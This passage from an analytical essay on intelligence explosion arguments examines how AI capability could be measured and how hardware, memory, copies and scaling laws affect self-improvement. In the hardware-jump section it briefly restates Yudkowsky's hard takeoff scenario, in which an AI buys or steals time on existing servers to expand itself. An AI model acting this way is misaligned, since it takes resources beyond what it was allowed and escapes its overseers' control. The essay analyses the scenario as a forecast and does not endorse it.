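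Lewis has similar doubts about chess itself. The best programs now never lose to people, largely because they never make a clear mistake, but few would conclude they are infinitely better at chess. The problem is worse outside games. If one student gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, their odds of answering a question correctly are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3. The first student is therefore 2.25 times as strong as the second at answering those questions, but nobody would say the first is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

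### Felten's argument from chess

In January 2018, in a series of posts for Princeton CITP, Felten used chess ratings to argue against an intelligence explosion. For more than thirty years, the Elo ratings of the best chess programs had risen in almost a straight line, even though computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms had both grown exponentially. If designing machines were like playing chess, a designer's performance would rise only with the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. If intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to log I, after a time T it has grown roughly in proportion to T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten finds it very plausible that machine design works like this, based on his study of how much more computers can achieve with more resources, though he doesn't claim to know it. He thinks the possibility is enough to cast doubt on Good's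 word "unquestionably".

Readers objected that the straight line came from Felten's choice of scale. In his reply, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018), he agreed that scores on another scale, which he called ExpElo, make exactly the same predictions and grow exponentially. ExpElo is the same measure as Bradley–Terry strength. The best programs had been gaining about 50 Elo points a year, which is a 33 percent annual increase in ExpElo, or a doubling about every two and a half years.

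Felten still preferred Elo as the more natural measure. Chess officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and the U.S. Chess Federation sorts players into classes that are each 200 points wide. These are good reasons to use Elo for sorting human players, but they aren't evidence about how fast a better designer would improve AI. One reader, Sami Liedes, replied that only the order of the players is real and any numbers are arbitrary. Felten thought this was arguably correct for chess, but pointed out that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in recognizing images. Even an error rate can be compared in more than one way, since a drop from 2 percent to 1 percent can be counted as a gain of one percentage point in accuracy or as a halving of errors.

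The choice matters a great deal in Felten's equation. If Elo ratings rise with the logarithm of the input, then strength rises with some power of the input. Suppose the rate of progress in AI depends on a designer's strength instead of on something like an Elo rating. The equation then becomes

dI/dt = kIʳ

where r, the growth exponent, depends on how much strength each doubling of the input brings. If r is one half, intelligence grows with the square of time. If r is 1, it grows exponentially, and if r is more than 1, it reaches infinity in finite time. The same thirty years of chess results are compatible with any of these, since nothing in them shows whether progress in AI would follow a designer's rating or a designer's strength. And people wrote those chess programs. The programs didn't design their successors, so their history is an example of progress without the feedback that the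 doubling argument is about.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, gave Kelly a similar account of progress. According to Kelly, Kurzweil wrote that AI advances by levels, and that each new level requires an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. Kelly considers this almost the opposite of an explosion. But if each level made machines ten times as productive at research and the levels arrived at a steady pace, productivity would grow exponentially. Kelly also says that AI systems are not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. He can't know that if there is no scale for measuring intelligence, as he argues elsewhere in the essay.

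Felten has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the choice between Elo and strength. In any chess position, at least one move is best, so there is a limit to how well anyone can play. Suppose a player named Alice makes a mistake on 1 percent of her moves and a game lasts fifty moves, so she makes about one mistake every two games. Against a perfect opponent, she would score half the points in the games where she makes no mistake, and so at least a quarter of the points overall. That puts her no more than 200 points below perfection. Felten cites an estimate by the chess researcher Ken Regan that perfect play has a rating of about 3600. At the time, the best programs were already rated 3400 or 3500. They have since improved so much that they would nearly always draw from the normal starting position, so tournaments start their games from unequal positions, as Lewis describes.

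This shows that self-improvement at chess would soon stop, but it is weak evidence about AI design, which has no fixed rules and no known best move.

### Growth to infinity

Growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on another, so neither word describes machine progress until someone has chosen a scale. Ord looks for a property that stays the same when the scale changes. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without limit, the other must too. For example, a quantity and its logarithm are similar.

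Suppose that some measure of intelligence equals 1/(1 − t), where t is the time in years. It is 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and 1,000 after 0.999 years, and it passes every finite number before the end of the year. Its base-10 logarithm at those moments is only 1, 2 and 3. But the logarithm also passes every finite number before the end of the year. So if intelligence grows to infinity in finite time on one scale, it does so on every similar scale. (Ord also shows that this would require rounds of improvement whose length shrinks toward zero.)

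But some reasonable measures are not similar. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a machine's failure rate falls to zero on a certain day, its average time between failures becomes infinite that day, but its accuracy only reaches 100 percent. The infinity doesn't mean that anything impossible has happened. Ord compares it to the infinity at the edge of a black hole in an early mathematical description. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates and not from anything in nature. In chess, too, the average number of moves between a program's mistakes goes to infinity as it approaches perfect play, while its rating only approaches about 3600.

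METR, an organization that tests AI systems, publishes a popular measure of AI progress called the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Ord warns that a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at these kinds of tasks, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer, but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job.

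Ord's result helps determine whether a mathematical model leads to infinity. It is less helpful with the doubling argument, because ten doublings are a finite increase, which can look enormous on one scale and small on another.

Dates are more useful, because they don't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose a machine that matches a laboratory's whole staff appears in March, and in June another machine solves in an afternoon a problem the entire field has worked on for ten years. These events are three months apart, whatever numbers anyone assigns to the machines. We can therefore describe a hard takeoff by what machines can do and when they can first do it, without claiming how many times more intelligent they have become.

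### Is "more intelligent" enough?

We could avoid all these problems by claiming only, as Good did, that each machine is more intelligent than the one before. But the gains could then keep shrinking. If the human team is at 0 and the gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the machines never reach 1.

On an ordinal scale, this series can't be distinguished from one that doubles. Replacing each level x with 1/(1 − x) turns 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 into 1, 2, 4 and 8. The machines and their order stay the same, and an ordinal scale provides no reason to prefer either set of numbers. Someone who had watched ten machines in a row outdo their designers, but knew only their ranks, couldn't tell whether the series would keep growing without limit or soon level off just above the human level.

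Shrinking gains can still add up without limit. If the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total eventually passes any level, and Ord's mathematics requires only this of the improvements in a model that reaches infinity. But it would take more than 33,000 rounds to gain ten units, so this progress would be too slow for a hard takeoff unless the rounds were extremely short.

The ordinal version gives no way to compare the sizes of the gains. People can often make such comparisons roughly without proper units. Lewis gives the example of democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Chalmers's conclusion needs only this kind of judgment, because his comparison with a mouse is between two gaps and doesn't require a zero point. His proof needs more, because its steps must be equal in size or in ratio.

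### Doublings that someone could measure

Several quantities related to AI research do have a true zero, so "2X" has a definite meaning for each, though none of these meanings is quite "twice as intelligent".

In the simplest sense, a system is twice as intelligent if it does the same thinking in half the time. Lewis notes that a company can double a model's speed by running it on more hardware, and most people wouldn't say that this makes the model smarter. Speed does affect ability, because an answer from GPT-4 in one second is usually more useful than an answer from GPT-5 in a year. But if "2X" means only that a machine thinks twice as fast as the team, the machine can't produce any design that the team couldn't have reached by working longer.

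Many recent economic models use computing efficiency, which is how much AI labor a company gets from a given number of chips. Doubling it means the same chips can run twice as many copies of a system. Ord points out that these models describe an explosion of labor, not of intelligence. He thinks they may underestimate what could happen, because the AI systems could also put some effort into making their successors more intelligent.

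Vaintrob counts the time horizon among the few measures with natural units, since a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. Lewis accepts that the hours are real but doubts that they measure capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

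Lewis suggests that the doublings come partly from the way people work. The time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder, so steady gains in ability look like exponential gains in hours. Every additional 6 percent of METR's tasks that a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its time horizon. The hours also depend on whom METR times. On tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to provide the standard times. Here "2X" still clearly means that a system can complete tasks that take people twice as long, but Lewis seems right that this is not the same as being twice as capable.

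Research output is the measure of intelligence that best fits the doubling argument. A machine that does as much AI research in a month as 200 people has twice the output of a team of 100. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a related quantity called uplift, which is how many times as much work people get done with AI as without it. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the uplift in coding rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Employees probably overestimate it, and one outside estimate for AI research labor as a whole was 1.7.

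Even with a ratio scale, people can disagree about how fast something is doubling. Going from 1.25 to 4 in seven months is a doubling about every four months. But the forecasters prefer to subtract 1 from the uplift, so that no help from AI counts as zero. The same answers then rise from 0.25 to 3, which is a doubling about every two months. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures growth in the whole multiplier and the second measures growth in only the part added by AI.

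Output is also an imperfect guide to ability. Zinedine Zidane didn't run ten times as fast as an ordinary professional footballer, as Lewis observes, but the best players can earn many times what ordinary professionals do. A small advantage in designing AI systems could likewise produce a much larger difference in results, or a large advantage could produce a small one. Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure of AI progress because the price customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, even though it doesn't show how much more capable the model is.

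Counting output in human researchers works well while machines do the kind of work that people do, but it also fails when they start to do work that people can't. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. If an average physicist would never have discovered it, and a thousand would have done no better, then no number of them would have matched Einstein's output on this problem.

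Despite that limit, the doubling step can be restated as a claim that someone could check, that a design team can build a system that does twice as much AI research in a month as the team does. The system would have to do every part of the job, but it wouldn't need any ideas beyond the team's reach. Two copies of a machine that only equaled the team would be enough, provided the laboratory could afford the hardware to run both and the copies didn't duplicate each other's work.

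## Could more hardware make a mind more intelligent?

A laboratory with a machine equal to its whole staff can buy a second set of chips and run two such machines. This takes money but no new idea about how minds work. Several mental functions also depend directly on hardware. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives this as a reason to expect machines to improve faster than people have. People have had to work with the same brains, but an AI could spend its earnings on larger and faster hardware for itself.

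### Speed of thought

The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at about 100 meters a second, and neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. Nobody can raise these limits much in a living brain, but a program runs faster on a faster computer. Hall imagined a human-level AI whose hardware became a thousand times as fast in ten years. It could then read a book in one second, take a college course in ten minutes, and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. His forecast requires chips to double in speed every year. If they doubled every two years, the hardware would be 32 times as fast after ten years.

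Extra hardware can make today's language models faster, but only up to a point. Most of them write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so one chip can't write the first half of an answer while another writes the second. Engineers can divide the calculation for a single token among many chips, but the chips have to exchange results before the next token can begin. With enough chips, the exchange takes longer than the calculation.

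### Memory and knowledge

Most people can keep only a handful of unrelated items in mind. This makes it hard to multiply 347 by 586 without paper, even though every step is easy.

A language model's input is the closest thing it has to working memory, and can contain a long document, a whole program, or a record of the model's work so far. The model stores a set of numbers for each token of input so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. These numbers are called the KV cache, which grows in proportion to the length of the input. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, long conversations strain the chips' fast memory, and operators have to move parts of the cache to slower memory.

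Twice as much memory allows an input about twice as long. Processing that input takes more than twice as much computation, because the standard design compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. More memory also stops helping once everything relevant fits, and models have tended to miss details in the middle of long inputs.

More speed or a longer input can help an existing model, but stored knowledge is harder to increase. A model stores its knowledge in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A company with more hardware can build a network with twice as many parameters, but the larger network holds no knowledge until the company trains it, which takes weeks or months and usually more data.

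Brain size is a poor guide to what a larger network would achieve. Hall notes that Neanderthals had brains about 10 percent larger than those of modern humans, yet he says their technology hardly changed in 100,000 years. He infers that modern humans had a general ability to learn that Neanderthals lacked. Stone tools are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and archaeologists still disagree about how inventive Neanderthals were. But the example does count against any simple rule that bigger brains are more intelligent.

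### Search

Chess players look for a good move by considering the possible replies, then the replies to those. If every position offers about 30 moves, looking one move further ahead means examining 30 times as many positions, so the hardware has to double about five times to do it in the same time. Good programs examine far fewer positions by ignoring unpromising moves, but the number still multiplies with each step. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle" in which most problems are like this, so exponentially more computing power brings only steady gains and self-improvement soon dies out. He offers it as one of several possibilities and doesn't expect it.

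More hardware also lets a model make more attempts at the same problem. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the model has a 65 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in ten attempts and an 88 percent chance in twenty. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of finding the answer. Someone or something also has to recognize the right answer. A computer can do this for a formal proof, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction is good.

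Since September 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the highest score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Some of the difference must come from the longer reasoning, which uses more hardware for each answer. But a model that hadn't been trained to use the extra steps would have gained much less from them.

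### Copies and communication

It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a researcher, and nobody can copy one. Running another copy of an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) takes only hardware and electricity. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, has a measure called Agents per Megawatt, which is the number of agents a system can run at once per megawatt of power while meeting minimum response speeds.

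Copies are most useful when a job divides into independent parts, such as testing a thousand versions of a program. They may do much less for a single hard problem. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that experiments have shown steep diminishing returns on such problems, and that the gains may stop altogether. He concludes that more agents add speed more than intelligence. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like, so his extrapolation to a billion agents is very uncertain. The blog's introduction to his essay mentions a possible counterexample. Many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. But a few agents with more time might also have solved it, so we can't tell from this one success how much the number of agents mattered.

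Copies can also share blind spots. The scientific community, which Hall uses as his template, can recover from one member's mistaken outlook because its members are wrong in different ways. A thousand copies of one model start with the same tendencies, although a laboratory could give them different instructions or mix several models.

Communication gives machines a clearer advantage. People speak only a few words a second, while AI agents can send each other whole documents almost instantly. Copies of the same model might exchange their internal calculations without putting them into words. But ten agents form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. If every agent reported to every other, they would spend most of their time reading, and faster connections wouldn't change that. Large groups of agents need a way to decide who has to know what, as companies do.

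### What the units establish

The claim that one machine has twice the working memory of another is definite, because input length has a true zero. So do tokens per second, the number of parameters, the number of positions a program examines, the number of agents, and the data they exchange per second. An engineer can double any of these and check the result. This partly answers the objection that "twice as intelligent" has no meaning, because "twice" can describe each function that supports intelligence even if it can't describe intelligence itself.

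If the new machine has more of every function and can leave any surplus unused, it should be at least as capable as the old one. Like Felten's center fielders, it would rank higher whatever weight each function had. But the units don't add up to one number, since nobody knows how many extra agents are worth as much as doubling the input length. Doubling a function also doesn't necessarily double performance, which researchers have to measure separately.

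Even "twice as much hardware" can mean several things, because running a model requires arithmetic, memory, and fast links between chips. Li (2026) compares chips on all three in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents that operate a computer and chatbots that answer questions can need very different amounts of memory for the same amount of arithmetic. A data center that doubled its capacity for arithmetic but not its memory might run hardly any more agents than before.

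### The fast dog

A common objection is that running a dog's mind faster wouldn't make it more intelligent. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the technological singularity, asked in 1993 whether a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. Hall similarly argues that a program gives the same answers sooner on a faster computer, so speed doesn't change what it can eventually do. He wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially.

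The objection is right about speed, but it weakens the doubling argument less than it seems to. Speeding up a dog produces no AI research because a dog does none to begin with, whereas the machine in the doubling argument already does the whole team's job. If it ran a thousand times as fast, and the job were all thinking, it would do a year of the team's work in about nine hours. A hard takeoff is a claim about how soon things happen, so this speed would matter even if the machine never had an idea beyond the team's reach. A machine that learns would also change over the thousand years' worth of thinking it could do in one year.

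More memory can let a mind solve problems that no increase in speed would. For example, a simple machine might read a row of brackets and check that each opening bracket has a closing partner. To do this, it has to count the brackets that are still open. With three bits of memory it can count only to 7, so it fails if eight brackets are open at once, however fast it runs. With four bits it can count to 15.

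But the extra bit helps only because the machine already has a method that uses it. The psychologist Alexander Luria spent many years studying Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian who could recite long lists years after hearing them. Shereshevsky often had trouble following the gist of a story because each word called up vivid images that distracted him. His memory didn't make him a better thinker, and in some ways it made thinking harder.

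AI researchers also have notebooks and computers already, so a larger working memory would help them less than it would help the bracket machine. On Hall's view, more memory mostly saves time. Hall compares a growing mind to a growing reptile, which takes bigger bites as it grows but could have eaten the same food in smaller bites, given enough time.

Notebooks are probably not a full substitute for a larger working memory. People often make discoveries by noticing that two ideas belong together, which is harder when the ideas are on different pages, and they can't look up a connection they don't know exists. A machine that could keep an entire research field in its working memory might notice many such connections, if it was good at recognizing them. Better memory and more speed can therefore improve a mind's thinking when it has a workable method but lacks room or time, though they don't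 provide the method.

### Amdahl's law

Faster hardware rarely speeds up every part of a job. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out the consequences in 1967, and engineers now call the result Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a task becomes s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the speed of the whole task rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a 100-hour task includes 90 hours of thinking, doubling the speed of thought cuts the thinking to 45 hours and the whole task to 55, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even if thought were instant, the other ten hours would remain, so the speedup could never exceed ten times.

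Each further doubling of thinking speed speeds up the task by a smaller factor. The second brings the task to 3.1 times its original speed and the third to 4.7 times. After ten doublings, thought is 1,024 times as fast, but the task is only 9.9 times as fast. Doubling the task's speed in one step would require thought to become 2.25 times as fast. If thinking took up only half of the task, even instant thought could at most double the task's speed.

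The same formula applies to copies. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, a thousand agents finish it 9.9 times as fast as one agent. In AI research, faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for experiments, which need computing power of their own.

These limits apply to a fixed task, and people usually change how they work when one part of it becomes much faster. A researcher who could do a year's thinking between two experiments would choose the second more carefully, and might need fewer experiments in total. If this cut the ten remaining hours to five, the maximum gain would rise from tenfold to twentyfold. Amdahl's law is a good guide to what a laboratory would gain from faster hardware if it kept working the same way, but it doesn't account for what the laboratory might gain by reorganizing.

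### A jump from existing hardware

In Yudkowsky's hard takeoff scenario, the AI soon gains orders of magnitude more computing power without new chip factories, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on existing servers. By the time these quick gains run out, it is intelligent enough to design much better hardware.

The size of the jump depends on how much of the world's hardware the AI is already using. If it uses 1 percent, taking over the rest would give it a hundred times as much, or between six and seven doublings. If it uses a quarter, it can get only two doublings. Hall expected very little room for expansion. In 2007 he estimated that one AI of roughly human intelligence would need one of the ten or so most powerful supercomputers in the world, and those machines had many other users.

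Frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, now has more room to gain hardware. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to other uses. Redirecting the rest to frontier AI would at least double what it has, and any single developer would gain much more. But this hardware is already in use, so a company that wanted everyone else's chips would have to outbid their present users. Epoch AI also expects a shortage of computing power soon if current trends continue, especially for agents that work with long inputs.

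A developer can also gain many copies of a new model quickly, because the chips that trained it can run it afterwards. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running the finished model. If a company trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in three months, the same chips could do enough arithmetic to run it for 45 trillion tokens in the next three. One copy writing 50 tokens a second produces about 390 million tokens in that time, so the chips could in theory run more than 100,000 copies at once. The real number would be lower, because the copies need a lot of memory and use the chips less efficiently than training does. Still, the company could be running tens of thousands of copies almost as soon as training ended.

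Neither kind of jump can be repeated for long. Once every available chip is in use, the next doubling requires as many new chips as are already running.

### A loop that pays for its own chips

AI can keep increasing the amount of hardware only if it earns the money for more chips or helps to make them. It already earns some of this money, since AI companies spend part of their revenue on computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But people still make the investments, design most of the chips and build the factories.

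Repeatedly doubling hardware soon becomes very expensive. Anthropic's spending in that quarter was equivalent to about $40 billion a year, and five doublings would raise it to $1.28 trillion. The whole industry's capital spending on AI is only now approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks accelerating the production of computing power would require dramatic economic changes. Cheaper chips would help, but the doubling argument needs five more doublings after these, for a total of ten.

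AI might earn much of the money for more hardware. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate that leading developers' revenues will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if they keep growing fivefold each year, but warn that demand may not grow that fast. Chip production also limits how much hardware that money can buy. Li and Bye identify high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, as the main constraint on production, and new factories for it take years to build.

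Yudkowsky illustrates why such delays matter with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons appeared late, when fission products broke down. Without them, the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. Growth depended on the late neutrons, so the reaction took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had averaged 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not claim that AI resembles uranium, but the same reasoning applies to hardware. If better software and existing servers aren't enough to keep the growth going, its speed depends on how quickly factories can supply more hardware.

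Hardware is growing quickly even without such a loop. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. It has grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has grown slightly faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

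*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power can therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, largely because newer chips are better suited to the work. At this rate, the capacity to run agents doubles every five and a half months, and ten doublings take about four and a half years. Even if research output rose in proportion to the number of agents, that would be a soft takeoff.

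Even so, Li and Bye estimate that the hardware that manufacturers can produce through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. Working around the clock, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. These figures don't measure the quality of the work, but AI laboratories employ only thousands of researchers, and one-thousandth of the lowest estimate would be more than 30,000 agents. If agents could do all of a research team's work, a laboratory could use a tiny share of this hardware to run twice as many as it needed to match its staff.

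## How much better does performance get when hardware is doubled?

A laboratory can use extra hardware to run more copies of a system, or to make each copy better by letting it think for longer or by training a larger system. How much improving each copy helps varies a great deal between fields and also depends on the scale.

### Chess and Go

Chess has the longest record. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 points per doubling. Go programs gained almost the same, 74 points per doubling. Since 120 Elo points double a player's odds against any given opponent, each doubling of computing power came with about six-tenths of a doubling in those odds.

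The calculation from these historical figures may overstate the effect of hardware, because later programs had better algorithms as well as faster computers. A cleaner test is to have one program play itself and give one side twice as much time. *Doubling of time control*, on a chess programmers' forum, gives the results of such a test with the program Komodo 9.3 on a single processor core.

| Doubling of thinking time | Elo points gained | Strength multiplied by |
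|---|---|---|
| 1st | 144 | 2.3 |
| 2nd | 133 | 2.2 |
| 3rd | 112 | 1.9 |
| 4th | 101 | 1.8 |
| 5th | 93 | 1.7 |
| 6th | 73 | 1.5 |
| 7th | 59 | 1.4 |
| 8th | 51 | 1.3 |

Giving Komodo 256 times as much thinking time made it about 82 times as strong. At first, one doubling of time was enough to double its strength, but by the end even two doublings did not quite double it.

One forum member blamed the Elo system for the shrinking gains. With more time both sides make fewer mistakes, so more games end in draws, and the ratings move closer together even though the moves have improved. *Useful data*, a page from the wiki of the chess program Stockfish, gives some support to this. Stockfish 17 outscored Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo points in games from lopsided openings, but by only 72 points in games from balanced ones. In a comparison on the wiki that doesn't depend on ratings, Stockfish 14 needed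 about 16 times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 17 in the longer games, so three years of programming improved play about as much as four doublings of hardware.

The same page describes an older test in which Stockfish gained more from extra thinking time than from extra processor threads. It gained 218 Elo points from eight times as much thinking time, again about 73 per doubling, but only 179 from running on eight threads, because the threads partly duplicated one another's work. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a formula for Stockfish that implies a larger gain of 99 points per doubling.

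Chess programs that rely on neural networks show diminishing returns too. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small network with about $43 of rented computing, then varied how many searches it ran before each move. Going from 100 to 1,000 searches added 469 Elo points, going to 10,000 added another 189, and going to 100,000 added 137. The gain per doubling therefore fell from 141 points to 41. Each rating comes from a match of only 100 games, and the largest searches ran partly in parallel, which may have weakened the program's play, but the decline is too large for either to explain.

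### Weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues found similar relationships outside games. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with three-day temperature forecasts that were about a third of a degree Fahrenheit more accurate. The gains are so small partly because doubling a forecast's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. In predicting how proteins fold, a tenfold increase was associated with 6.7 more points on a 100-point scale, though only five systems had usable data. At the oil company BP, it was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of exploratory offshore wells that succeeded, after an adjustment for the easier oil running out. Gains of that size can't continue through three tenfold increases, because the success rate would exceed 100%.

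Thompson and colleagues conclude that steady improvement requires exponentially more computing power, whereas economists usually assume that output rises with some power of the inputs. For chess, this difference arises because they measure strength in Elo, which is a logarithmic scale. Without the logarithm, strength rises with roughly the 0.6 power of computing power, so ten doublings multiply it by about 66.

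### Training language models

Developers train a language model to predict the next token of a text. They score it by its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A/Cᵅ

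Here C is the training compute and A is a constant. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every word of a text with certainty. The rest of the loss is reducible, and the exponent α determines how quickly it falls as compute grows.

If α is 0.05, doubling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^−0.05, or about 0.966, a drop of about 3.4 percent. Halving the reducible loss takes twenty doublings (20 × 0.05 = 1), or about a million times the compute.

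Researchers at OpenAI found this exponent in 2020, in the first scaling law for language models to become widely known. They left out the floor, so in their law the whole loss is reducible. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that the loss on their graph falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. The returns to larger models were nearly as small, since doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5 percent. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the law became influential because it held over many orders of magnitude. Developers could use small models to predict how well a very expensive one would perform.

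In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that GPT-3 and other large models had too little training data for their size. The researchers' curve of loss against compute also bends, so further improvement takes even more compute than the 2020 law implies. Forethought considers this a sign of worse returns. That is correct for the total loss, but the curve would also bend this way if models were simply approaching the lowest possible loss.

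Including the floor can change the fitted exponent substantially. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving it out changed the exponent for one family of models by nearly a factor of two. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares many published laws and finds that nearly all those without a floor have exponents of about 0.05. In one case, adding the floor raised the exponent from 0.067 to 0.120, which would lower the increase in compute needed to halve the reducible loss from about 31,000-fold to about 320-fold.

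A law for a recent model is more favorable still. According to *Universal scaling law* (2026), Microsoft AI fitted this one to MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters:

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10²²)^(−0.177)

With this exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. When C is 10²², the total loss is 1.124, and halving the reducible part lowers the total to 0.910, a drop of 19 percent. No amount of compute would halve the total, because half of 1.124 is below the floor. The difference between the exponents 0.05 and 0.177 doesn't measure progress since 2020, because the two laws use different data and only one has a floor.

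*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found estimates like these hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they come from small models. But forecasts can be accurate. Using smaller models and three early checkpoints of MAI-Base-2, *Universal scaling law* predicted the model's final loss to within 0.3 percent, across a 130-fold increase in compute.

Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries to express the gains on a human scale. It uses "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, and scored about half a standard deviation higher on the SAT and 1.2 standard deviations higher on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The post guesses, partly from such comparisons, that a tenfold increase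 improves ability by a little more than one standard deviation of human ability within a profession. That is about a third of a standard deviation per doubling, or 5 points on the IQ scale. The post says this could be far off.

### Longer reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI published a chart of its new reasoning model o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for high school students. Each doubling of compute, whether used for training or for longer reasoning at run time, added about the same number of percentage points, which can't continue once a model is close to 100 percent. Forethought notes that returns like these are typical of brute-force methods, which try one possibility after another.

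OpenAI says o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, its previous major reasoning model. Redwood Research estimates that o3 was about one standard deviation better than o1, both on the AIME and in programming contests. This agrees with the rough figure from GPT-4, although some of the gain may have come from better algorithms or data.

How much a system gains from thinking longer also depends on how good it already is. Braun trained a second chess network with about a thirteenth as many parameters as the first, so each of its searches required less calculation. The smaller network had a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the larger one reached 2,925 with 1,000. A hundred times as many searches didn't make up for the smaller network's less accurate evaluation of positions.

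### Brains

A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, which is only two doublings. Yudkowsky uses this to argue against the idea that steady gains in intelligence require exponentially more hardware. Human intelligence evolved without a hundredfold increase in brain size, though the brain also improved in other ways over millions of years.

Yudkowsky doesn't think brain size alone explains the difference between humans and other apes. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger ape brain had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference must be in how the brain works, which he calls its algorithms. He also considers the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's supply. If better algorithms had let a smaller brain do the same work, and extra tissue had been of little use,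 natural selection should have shrunk the brain to save energy. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. He admits that we can learn very little from this about how much the additional tissue improved performance.

The genetic version of the argument starts from the similarity of human and chimpanzee DNA. Where the two align, only about 1.2 percent of the letters differ, and many of those differences probably have no effect on the brain. The changes that turned an ape's mind into a human one must therefore have been fairly few, and evolution found them without foresight, so perhaps a few good changes could improve a machine as much. However, a few changes can still be very hard to find, and evolution had hundreds of thousands of generations to find these. They were also changes in design, so they are little evidence of what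 more hardware would do for a mind whose design stayed the same.

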